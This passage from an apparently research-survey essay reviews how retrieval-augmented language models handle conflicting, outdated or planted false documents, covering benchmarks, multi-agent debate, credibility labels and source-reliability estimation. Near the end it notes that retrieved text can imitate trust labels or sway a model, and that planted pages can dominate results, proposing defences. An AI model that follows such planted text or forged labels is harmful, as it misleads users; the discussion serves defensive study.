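| Outdated information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | Give the latest answer and, optionally, mention older ones | 62 |
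| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the inaccurate source | 5 |

The desired response presents a dispute only when the conflict is about opinions or research. A page that still names Jeff Bezos as head of Amazon is outdated, so the model should answer "Andy Jassy" and may mention Bezos. If a search returned the altered biography of Waters among accurate ones, the model should answer only "Pink Floyd". In the *Prison Break* example, a response that gave both the correct and the false premiere dates counted as a failure. By this standard, a label should not ask for both answers when other sources show a passage to be false.

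The benchmark can't show whether models meet that standard, because only five questions involved misinformation. Cattan and colleagues suggest that search engines keep most false pages out of the top results. They chose questions likely to produce conflicts, so the counts don't show how common each type is in ordinary searches.

With a standard prompt, between 59% and 68% of responses had the desired form, depending on the model. Where a question had one correct answer, 87% to 92% of responses included it, so the models often found the answer but presented it badly. Asking a model to name the type of conflict and then write its response in a separate step raised the share of responses with the desired form by 9 points on average. Doing both in one step raised it by 5.5 points, and telling the model the annotators' classification raised it by 24. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies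 in recognising the type of conflict, which the best model did correctly for only 65.3% of the questions.

The next table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, in its reasoning mode, gave the desired kind of response.

| Type of conflict | Standard prompt | Both in one step | Type first, then response | Annotators' type supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 71.0% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 78.1% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
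| Conflicting opinions or research | 36.2% | 69.8% | 73.3% | 87.9% |
| Outdated or false information | 74.2% | 78.8% | 75.8% | 80.3% |

Reasoning about the conflict helped a lot with opinions but hardly at all with outdated or false information. It also made responses worse when there was no conflict. In failed responses, Cattan and colleagues found that models often hedged when the documents agreed or when one answer was newer. A language model graded the responses and agreed with human graders on 89 of 100 examples, so differences of a few points may mean little.

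### Several right answers and some false ones

One set of search results can contain more than one type of conflict. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, built RAMDocs, a dataset of 500 questions with search results of this kind. Each question has one to three right answers, because the name in it is ambiguous, and one to three documents support each right answer. The search results also include up to two documents with a substituted false answer and up to two irrelevant documents.

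Suppose a user asks when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for a professor of the same name, and an altered one gives 1998. The model should report 1963 and 1956 and leave out 1998. Wang and colleagues count a response as correct only if it includes every right answer and no false one.

Their method, MADAM-RAG, gives each document to a separate copy of the model, called an agent, which answers from that document alone. Another model, the aggregator, combines the answers into one and adds an explanation. The agents read this and may revise their answers. The process repeats until no agent changes its answer, for at most three rounds. Keeping the documents separate is meant to prevent an answer supported by three documents from overriding one supported by a single document.

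The table compares this debate with putting all the documents into one prompt. In the FaithEval questions, documents disagree but only one answer is right. AmbigDocs questions have several right answers, and their documents contain no added falsehoods.

| Model and method | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, one prompt | 27.3% | 54.2% | 32.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, debate | 43.1% | 58.2% | 34.4% |
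| Qwen2.5-72B, one prompt | 38.5% | 41.2% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, debate | 57.7% | 52.7% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o mini, one prompt | 21.0% | 51.5% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, debate | 38.5% | 63.0% | 28.0% |

The debate improved every score, but by only 2 to 6 points on RAMDocs, which requires a model to report some disagreements and suppress others. For a typical question with five or six documents, three rounds of debate take about 20 model calls instead of one.

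I suspect the gains are small because a debate produces no new evidence. If two documents give different birth years for the same basketball player, the agents can weigh the model's own memory, the number of documents on each side and signs of clumsy editing, all of which were available with the single prompt. Wang and colleagues also tested questions with two right answers, each supported by one document, and added as many as three documents promoting a false answer. The single prompt's score fell by 46%, and the debate's score also fell but remained the highest.

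On RAMDocs, additional rounds made the reported answers slightly more accurate, but the responses omitted more of the correct answers. Wang and colleagues consider this worthwhile because a false answer can do more harm than a missing one. That is reasonable for medical questions, but a user who wanted the professor's birth year gets nothing useful from a response that gives only the basketball player's.

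### False balance

A model that reports disagreements can make a weak claim look as strong as a well-supported one. Suppose its memory of Waters's band is 99% reliable and the altered biography comes from a forum that is 60% reliable. If their errors are independent, the odds are 66 to 1 in favour of Pink Floyd. The answer "Some sources say Pink Floyd and others say The Rolling Stones" would be accurate but wouldn't tell the reader that Pink Floyd is far more likely. Reporting disagreements would also help anyone who plants false pages, since the model would repeat their claims even when it had good reason to reject them.

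A scoring method can encourage the same fault. Liu and colleagues' ConflictScore splits a response into claims and counts those that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts. A lower score is better, and hedged wording can lower it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure treats all documents equally, so a conspiracy website counts as much as a reference work. A model trained to lower its score could learn to hedge on any fact that a single bad page contradicts.

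They used it to test GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B, which wrote short reports from conflicting documents on 100 topics. Between 51% and 54% of the claims were contested. An instruction to hedge lowered this by less than 2 points, and more detailed rules raised Qwen3-32B's figure from 53.9% to 55.8%. But the measure may also penalise good reports, because two opposing claims can both count as contested even when the report attributes each to its source.

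Telling a model about specific conflicts worked better. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, Liu and colleagues had models answer with search results, check their answers for conflicts and answer again. Among the questions with detected conflicts, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and made 5 of its 171 right ones wrong. The method can still go wrong when misleading documents outnumber accurate ones. In one case, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several documents said chewing it was illegal.

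A better target would give one answer and mention the disagreement: "They were in Pink Floyd. The biography I found names The Rolling Stones, which looks like a mistake." This gives both the copy editor and the friend settling the bet what they need, and it doesn't present the two claims as equally credible. For the Amazon example, the target could be: "Andy Jassy, according to a recent article. He seems to have replaced Jeff Bezos."

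The labeller still has to decide which answer such a target should endorse, as with follow and resist labels. The model also needs a way to distinguish the article naming Jassy from one naming Richard Fairbank. If the model endorses the wrong answer, the user at least sees that another exists and can check.

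## Making the label depend on the source

If a search returns an article from a news agency naming Andy Jassy as head of Amazon and one from an anonymous forum naming Richard Fairbank, information about their sources would help the model choose between them. A developer can include each article's source in the input and make the training target depend on it.

Li and colleagues raise this possibility in a remark about future work. Their method ranks every relevant passage above the model's memory, and they suggest a longer order of priority:

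source 1 > source 2 > memory > source 3 > irrelevant passages from any source

A passage from source 1 or 2 that contradicts memory would then get a follow label, and one from source 3 a resist label.

### One passage, two targets

Let s be the standing of the source, such as "high" or "low". The model reads s together with the question q and the passage c, and training lowers

−log p(y | q, c, s)

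where y is the target. A developer could choose y by a fixed rule, or could use the true answer every time. The table shows both options for the question about Waters and Gilmour's band.

| Input | Target chosen by rule | Target always true |
|---|---|---|
| Altered passage, s = high | The Rolling Stones | Pink Floyd |
| Altered passage, s = low | Pink Floyd | Pink Floyd |
| Original passage, either s | Pink Floyd | Pink Floyd |

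Even if the training target is always the true answer, the model can learn to trust good sources, because passages marked "high" are right more often. Suppose "high" sources are more accurate than the model's memory and "low" sources are less accurate. A model that learned this and gave the more probable answer would follow "high" passages and reject "low" ones, unless something else in the text revealed the error.

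Choosing the target by rule needs less data, since any altered passage can appear once with each mark. But it trains the model to state falsehoods, and the developer has to decide in advance which sources the model should trust over its memory. Always using the true answer avoids both problems, as long as good sources in the training data are wrong at a realistic rate. If every passage marked "high" were true, the model would learn that these sources are never wrong.

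The source's standing matters only to users who want the truth, and not to the copy editor who asks what the biography says.

### Credibility-aware generation

In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained models to use such marks, which they call credibility labels. Their method, credibility-aware generation (CAG), starts from existing sets of questions and documents. A retriever scores how well each document, or each sentence, matches the question, and software converts each score to high, medium or low. GPT-3.5 then receives the question, the labelled documents and the correct answer, and writes an explanation that refers to both the content and the labels. This explanation replaces the original answer as the training target.

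The loss is ordinary fine-tuning loss with the labels added to the input:

L = −Σ log p(y_i | q, (s_1, c_1), …, (s_n, c_n), y_<i)

Here s_j is the label of document c_j, y_i is the i-th token of the explanation and y_<i is everything before it. Pan and colleagues report about 15,000 training examples, but the counts in their appendix add up to 27,440. Without the 12,552 examples from PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, the total is 14,888, so the reported figure may exclude them.

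These training labels measure relevance, not truth, so the retriever would probably label the altered biography of Waters "high", just like the original. Pan and colleagues don't describe any deliberately false documents in the training data. A model can do well on this data by learning that the answer is usually in the documents labelled "high", which gives it no practice in rejecting a relevant document from a bad source.

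For testing, they built labels that also reflect age and source. With R for relevance and S for source reliability, each from 1 to 3, T for the document's age and h for the time that news on the question stays current, the level is

min( max(R − ⌊T/h⌋, 1), S )

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Suppose an article from a reputable site (S = 3) matches the question well (R = 3) but is ten weeks old, and news on the subject stays current for a month. Its age lowers it by two levels, so its label is "low".

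The next table gives results on three of the seven test sets. Each HotpotQA question requires several facts to answer. EvolvingTempQA mixes current news with irrelevant or outdated documents. NewsPollutedQA has multiple-choice questions about the news, with real articles and fake ones written by language models. In these results, 75% of the NewsPollutedQA articles were fake.

| Model and input | HotpotQA | EvolvingTempQA | NewsPollutedQA |
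|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, documents only | 28.0% | 43.3% | 17.9% |
| Llama-2-7B, with labels | 37.6% | 48.6% | 21.3% |
| Llama-2-7B after CAG training, with labels | 50.9% | 82.6% | 44.2% |
| ChatGPT, documents only | 33.4% | 57.9% | 23.1% |
| ChatGPT, with labels | 42.2% | 67.3% | 40.8% |
| ChatGPT, with labels and a reasoning prompt | 46.0% | 80.6% | 45.0% |

Training on relevance labels helped even when the test labels reflected age and source. Pan and colleagues conclude that the method generalises to new kinds of credibility. But the gain may partly come from the explanations that the trained models also learned to write. Without any training, ChatGPT came close to the trained Llama model on the two news sets when prompted to reason about the labelled documents. Long responses also have an advantage in the scoring, because a response counts as correct if it contains the reference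 answer anywhere.

They also trained Llama-2-7B on the same questions without labels or explanations. Because this comparison removes both, it can't show how much the labels contributed. A model trained on the explanations with the labels deleted would have been a better control.

Credibility labels raised ChatGPT's score on NewsPollutedQA by almost 18 points, although Pan and colleagues say that existing models are not very sensitive to them. When half of the articles were fake, the labels raised its score by 26 points to 60.4%, while the trained Llama-2-7B scored 47.3%. Mistral-7B did best after training, with 67.9%.

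All these scores are poor, given that every fake article in NewsPollutedQA is labelled "low". Discarding the documents with that label should have left only real news, but ChatGPT then scored just 29.1% on the version with 75% fake articles, where guessing would give 25%. This is probably because the formula takes the lowest of its components, so a reputable article that the retriever scores as a poor match is also labelled "low" and discarded. Separate labels for relevance and reliability would avoid this.

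### Changing only the label

A direct test of whether a model uses a source's standing is to keep the question and passage the same and change only the label. For an altered passage c′ with the false answer a′, the effect of the label is

D = p(a′ | q, c′, s = high) − p(a′ | q, c′, s = low)

A model that ignores the labels has D = 0, and one that always follows them has D = 1. The ideal value depends on the question. If a model is almost certain that "Pink Floyd" is the right answer, even a good source shouldn't change its answer, so the test should include questions on which the model's memory is weak. The test should also include irrelevant passages labelled "high", to check that the model doesn't copy from them.

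Pan and colleagues ran part of this test. They kept the documents the same but labeled them using the answer key instead of the retriever, marking documents that contained the supporting evidence "high" and all others "low".

| Questions | CAG-7B, retriever's labels | CAG-7B, answer-key labels | CAG-13B, retriever's labels | CAG-13B, answer-key labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMHQA | 56.2% | 69.8% | 60.4% | 65.0% |
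| MuSiQue | 34.0% | 62.6% | 40.8% | 65.6% |
| ASQA | 49.6% | 50.5% | 51.0% | 52.5% |

The trained models clearly use the labels, at least on the first two sets. But the new labels mark the documents that contain the answer, so better scores show only that correct labels help. Pan and colleagues don't report what happens when a false passage is labelled "high" and a true one "low".

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, isolated the effect of the source more cleanly. They gave 13 open models two tables about an invented person, place or product that disagreed on one detail, such as a nationality. They then attributed the tables to different sources without changing the content. The models had no memory of these invented subjects, and both values were plausible. The measure was the change in the probability of one table's answer when the sources were added:

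SP = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

All 13 models preferred information with a named source to information marked as having no source. In the overall ranking, government agencies came first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. The size of the preference varied a lot. Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, preferred a government agency to no source by 29.6 points, but preferred an agency to a social media user by only 3.4 points.

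When the same social media user's table appeared twice, all the models reversed the ranking and preferred it to the government's. This repetition shifted preferences by 30 points on average, and attributing the two copies to different users shifted them by 34. Naming both users above a single copy shifted them by only 6, so the models were responding mainly to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people who supported it.

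To correct this, Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one table appeared twice. With P₀ for the original model's answer probabilities, P for those of the model in training, U for the prompt without repetition and R for the prompt with it, the loss was

L = 0.2 · KL(P₀(U) ‖ P(U)) + 0.8 · KL(P₀(U) ‖ P(R))

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The larger term trains the model to answer the repeated prompt as the original model answered the unrepeated one. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repeating an unsourced claim against a government agency from 45.9 points to 9.6. The training used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, so its effect carried over to new types of source.

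This training depends on the source, but its target is the original model's preference instead of the true answer. If the model overrates government agencies on some subject, the training preserves the mistake. Schuster and colleagues don't prescribe a ranking of sources because they think no single one suits every context.

Their test sets one source against another, so it can't show whether a model will drop its own answer for a good source. Three other studies test this by varying the accuracy that the prompt attributes to a source. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models followed the same claim more often as its source's stated accuracy rose. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), Gemma and Claude responded to whether the stated accuracy was 20%, 50% or 90%, GPT changed comparatively little, and Qwen adopted wrong answers at similar rates throughout.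 In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its correct answer when the source's stated accuracy was 20% and gave it up at 90%. Giving it up may have been reasonable if Claude was less than 90% sure.

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) found a clearer fault in how Gemma and Qwen use a source's stated accuracy. On multiple-choice questions where guessing is right 25% of the time, a source with 25% accuracy provides no information, and an answer from a source with 0% accuracy must be wrong. Both models moved towards the source's answer in both cases. They also moved further for a source with 1% accuracy than for one with 5%. Stating the accuracy in the prompt is therefore not enough to make every model use it correctly, which is a reason to train models on what the labels mean.

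Explicitly telling a model to ignore unreliable sources often fails too. *The SMeL Test* (2025) had models summarise two documents, one from a reliable source such as Wikipedia and one from Reddit, with instructions to disregard unreliable material. Reddit still influenced 57% to 87% of the summaries by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3, as graded by a language model.

*Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) compares sets of evidence that are identical except for their trust labels, but its prompt allows the label to affect only the model's confidence and whether it searches for more evidence, not its verdict. This makes sense for a fact-checker that can search further, but an assistant that has to answer from one passage about an unfamiliar person may have little besides the source to go on.

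### Ratings from agreement among sources

This approach also requires rating how reliable the sources are. Doing this by hand takes a lot of work, so some researchers estimate reliability from how much documents or sources agree.

Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, compare the documents that a search returns for one question. An embedding model turns each document into a vector, so that documents with similar meanings have vectors close together. They assume that an unobserved true document exists and that reliable documents lie near it. Let d_i be the expected squared distance from document i to the true one, and δ_ij the expected squared distance between documents i and j. Their model implies

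δ_ij = d_i + d_j

so any three documents i, j and k give three equations with three unknowns. Solving them gives

d_i = ½ (δ_ij + δ_ik − δ_jk)

The credibility score is 1/d_i, so it can be calculated without knowing the true document. Adila and colleagues calculate a set of scores with each of several embedding models. In one version of the method, the language model answers once for each set of scores, with that set in its prompt, and software picks the answer closest in meaning to the others. In another, the scores change how much attention the model gives to each document.

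The table compares the multi-prompt version with ordinary use of the same documents. InstructRAG is a competing method in which the model reasons about each document's relevance.

| Model and method | HotpotQA | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 43.0% | 60.3% | 59.7% | 74.1% |
| Mistral-7B, CrEst | 50.0% | 63.5% | 64.3% | 75.9% |
| Mistral Nemo, ordinary | 45.6% | 57.5% | 55.8% | 72.8% |
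| Mistral Nemo, CrEst | 56.4% | 61.9% | 65.9% | 78.3% |
| Mistral Nemo, InstructRAG | 64.8% | 71.3% | 74.0% | 81.2% |
| Gemma-7B, ordinary | 26.6% | 48.8% | 42.7% | 58.8% |
| Gemma-7B, CrEst | 22.6% | 70.3% | 73.8% | 79.2% |

CrEst usually helps, though InstructRAG did better on Mistral Nemo. Some of the gain may come from choosing among several answers rather than from the credibility scores. These tests also mostly measure whether the method finds the documents that contain the answer, so a high score again partly reflects relevance.

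This method works less well on altered documents. Changing "Pink Floyd" to "The Rolling Stones" in a long biography leaves most of the text unchanged, so the vector should move only slightly. When Adila and colleagues swapped the answers in a growing share of documents, the altered and unaltered ones became harder to tell apart by distance, and accuracy fell.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, compare answers instead of vectors. They rate whole sources, such as a news site or a social media account, over many questions. Their method, RA-RAG, gets a separate answer from each source's documents. It discards answers that the documents don't support, groups answers with the same meaning and then estimates reliability as follows:

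1. Give every source i the same weight, v_i = 1.
2. For each question, take the answer with the largest total weight as correct.
3. Set w_i to the share of source i's answers that match these, leaving out questions it couldn't answer.
4. Set v_i = N·w_i − 1, where N is the number of sources, and return to step 2 until the weights settle.

For each question, the system checks sources from most to least reliable until it finds four with relevant documents, then takes a weighted vote among them.

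In one example, the question is when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* began. Three of the six sources had no answer. Two, with estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, gave November 2018, and one, with 0.89, gave the correct date, November 2017. The formula gives the two 2018 answers weights of 0.56 and 0.92, which total 1.48, and the 2017 answer a weight of 4.34. The weighted vote therefore chooses 2017, while a simple majority vote would have chosen 2018.

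Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG on simulated sources, each of which gave false information at a set rate. Consulting only four sources reduced accuracy only slightly. With 1,000 sources available, RA-RAG scored 76.8% with about nine model calls per question, compared with 78.0% when it consulted all of them. In a harsher test, some of the nine sources were right only 10% of the time. Majority voting's accuracy fell sharply once there were more than four of these unreliable sources, but RA-RAG's did not, presumably because the unreliable sources didn't all give the same false answer.

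They also estimated the reliability of two politicians and a breaking-news account on X by checking their claims against Google News results.

| Source | Estimated reliability | Reliability by fact-check | Claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 17.5% | 16.5% | 94.9% |
| Politician B | 53.9% | 60.6% | 93.2% |
| Account on X | 66.0% | 73.8% | 79.5% |

The estimates are close, but calling every claim by Politician A false would have been right 83.5% of the time. The politicians' claims came from PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, and the news results may have included PolitiFact's verdicts or reports about those verdicts. PolitiFact also picks claims that seem to need checking, so a politician's score there doesn't measure the reliability of everything they say.

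### Three copies against one correct source

Agreement among sources is good evidence only if they reach their answers independently. Suppose four news sites answer 100 questions. All four are right on 80. On the other 20, three sites republish the same false agency report and the fourth is right. The three copying sites are therefore 80% reliable, and the fourth is 100% reliable.

| | Each copying site | Fourth site |
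|---|---|---|
| True reliability | 80% | 100% |
| Reliability estimated by RA-RAG | 100% | 80% |
| Weight, 4w − 1 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Total weight on the 20 disputed questions | 9.0 | 2.2 |

The copying sites win the first vote on every disputed question, so the method rates them as always right. The next round gives the same result by a larger margin, and the process stops with the sites ranked in the wrong order.

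CrEst makes the same mistake. Suppose the three copies differ slightly in wording, so that the squared distance is 0.1 between any two copies and 1 between each copy and the correct report. For a copy, d = ½(0.1 + 0.1 − 0.1) = 0.05, which gives a credibility score of 1/d = 20. For the correct report, d = ½(1 + 1 − 0.1) = 0.95, which gives a score of about 1.05.

Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when more than half of the documents are unreliable, but they cite research suggesting that such majorities are rare. Unreliable majorities would be common under attack, as in Amirshahi and colleagues' health tests, where misleading pages dominated the top results.

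Checking the 100 answers by hand would give the right ratings but wouldn't fix the vote. The three copying sites would get a weight of 2.2 each, or 6.6 together, and still outvote the fourth site, which has 3.0. The system must also recognise that the three sites share one report and count it once, which makes the vote 3.0 to 2.2 in favour of the true answer. A reworded copy looks much like independent confirmation, and Schuster and colleagues point out that removing duplicates is harder in real collections than in their experiment, where the copies were identical.

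### Lists of publishers and dates

A developer can use an outside list instead of depending on agreement. *Multi-Channel Mitigation* assigns its labels first from a manual list of about 150 web domains, then from ratings of about 6,100 more by Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates news outlets. Peer-reviewed journals, governments and wire services count as high, most mainstream news as medium, and tabloids and social media as low. Most unlisted domains are labeled "unknown".

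Dates also help in judging a source. *SourceBench* (2026), a test of the web sources that AI answers cite, gives the top score for freshness to pages from the last year or so. That suits a question about who runs Amazon, but a page on who wrote a nineteenth-century novel doesn't become less reliable with age. The time limit in Pan and colleagues' formula works better here because it varies with the question.

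A system can also use reliability ratings without training the model on them. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each document's similarity to the question by a reliability score for its type of source, before the model sees any documents. To take invented figures, a forum post with a similarity of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.4 scores 0.36, so it ranks below a reference page with 0.6 and 0.9, which scores 0.54. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) ranks documents by a weighted average of trust and similarity. It also shows the model the trust scores and instructs it to rely more on documents with higher scores.

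This kind of ranking keeps many bad documents away from the model, but it can also remove the only document that answers the question. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) notes that restricting the search to an approved list has the same drawback, because no list covers every question. A model trained to use labels can still get a useful fact from a poor source when nothing better is available.

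### When the rating is wrong

A single rating per source ignores that reliability varies by subject. A football site may be excellent on transfers and poor on medicine. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Language models, however, generally rank newspapers above individuals. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark, Learn2Discern, that attributes altered answers to real news sites with outside reliability scores. The paper also lists as a limitation that credibility depends on the claim.

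Rating a source separately on each subject would help, but it requires checking more claims. If a source is right 90% of the time, checking 200 claims measures its accuracy with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Splitting those claims evenly across ten subjects leaves 20 per subject and a standard error of about 7 points, which is too large to reliably tell an 85% source from a 95% one. Rating sources on broad groups of subjects, such as health or sport, is a reasonable compromise.

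Ratings also go out of date. A newspaper may change owners, and Hwang and colleagues warn that a reliable account can suddenly spread falsehoods after someone hacks it. Since the rating is part of the input, an operator can correct it without retraining the model, which is an advantage over a fixed follow or resist label. But the model learns what each rating means during training. If "high" meant 95% reliable in the training data and an operator later gives that rating to sources that are 80% reliable, the model will rely on them too much.

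Finer labels may not solve this problem. Pan and colleagues found that 12 of 16 results got worse when they used scores from 0 to 9 instead of three levels. But they tested only models without CAG training, and their scores measured relevance, so a model trained on numerical reliability scores might do better.

The most serious objection is that ratings can entrench established outlets. *SourceBench* gives its highest authority score to government and university sites, major news organisations and established brands. Schuster and colleagues found that models already favour newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. If a small local paper is the first to report a new mayor, a system that rates the paper low will keep naming the old one. If low-rated sources rarely reach users, nobody has much reason to check them, so their ratings may never improve.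 *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) describes the Media Bias/Fact Check ratings as contested and centred on the English-speaking world, which makes them a weak basis for rating a newspaper in Lagos or Jakarta.

Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but note that lobbyists can capture institutions and that marginalised people may know more about their own situation than an official body does. The best response to these concerns is to rate sources on checked claims instead of fame, and to rate new sources "unknown" instead of "low". Checkers would also have to deliberately sample small outlets. The problem would remain, because somebody still chooses which claims to check.

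A document's credibility rating has to come from outside the document. *ReliableRAG* (2026) instead has a language model judge credibility from the text, with scores from 0 to 10. This can catch clumsy falsehoods, but a well-written one gives the model little evidence that it is false. Whoever writes a document also controls its wording, and *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (Ho, Islam and colleagues, 2026) shows that text inside a document can change how readily a model follows it.

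The software must also prevent text in a document from being mistaken for a label. Pan and colleagues put the label in plain words before each document, so a forum post could include the same words before a false claim. A developer can prevent this by marking real labels with a symbol that the software strips from all retrieved text.
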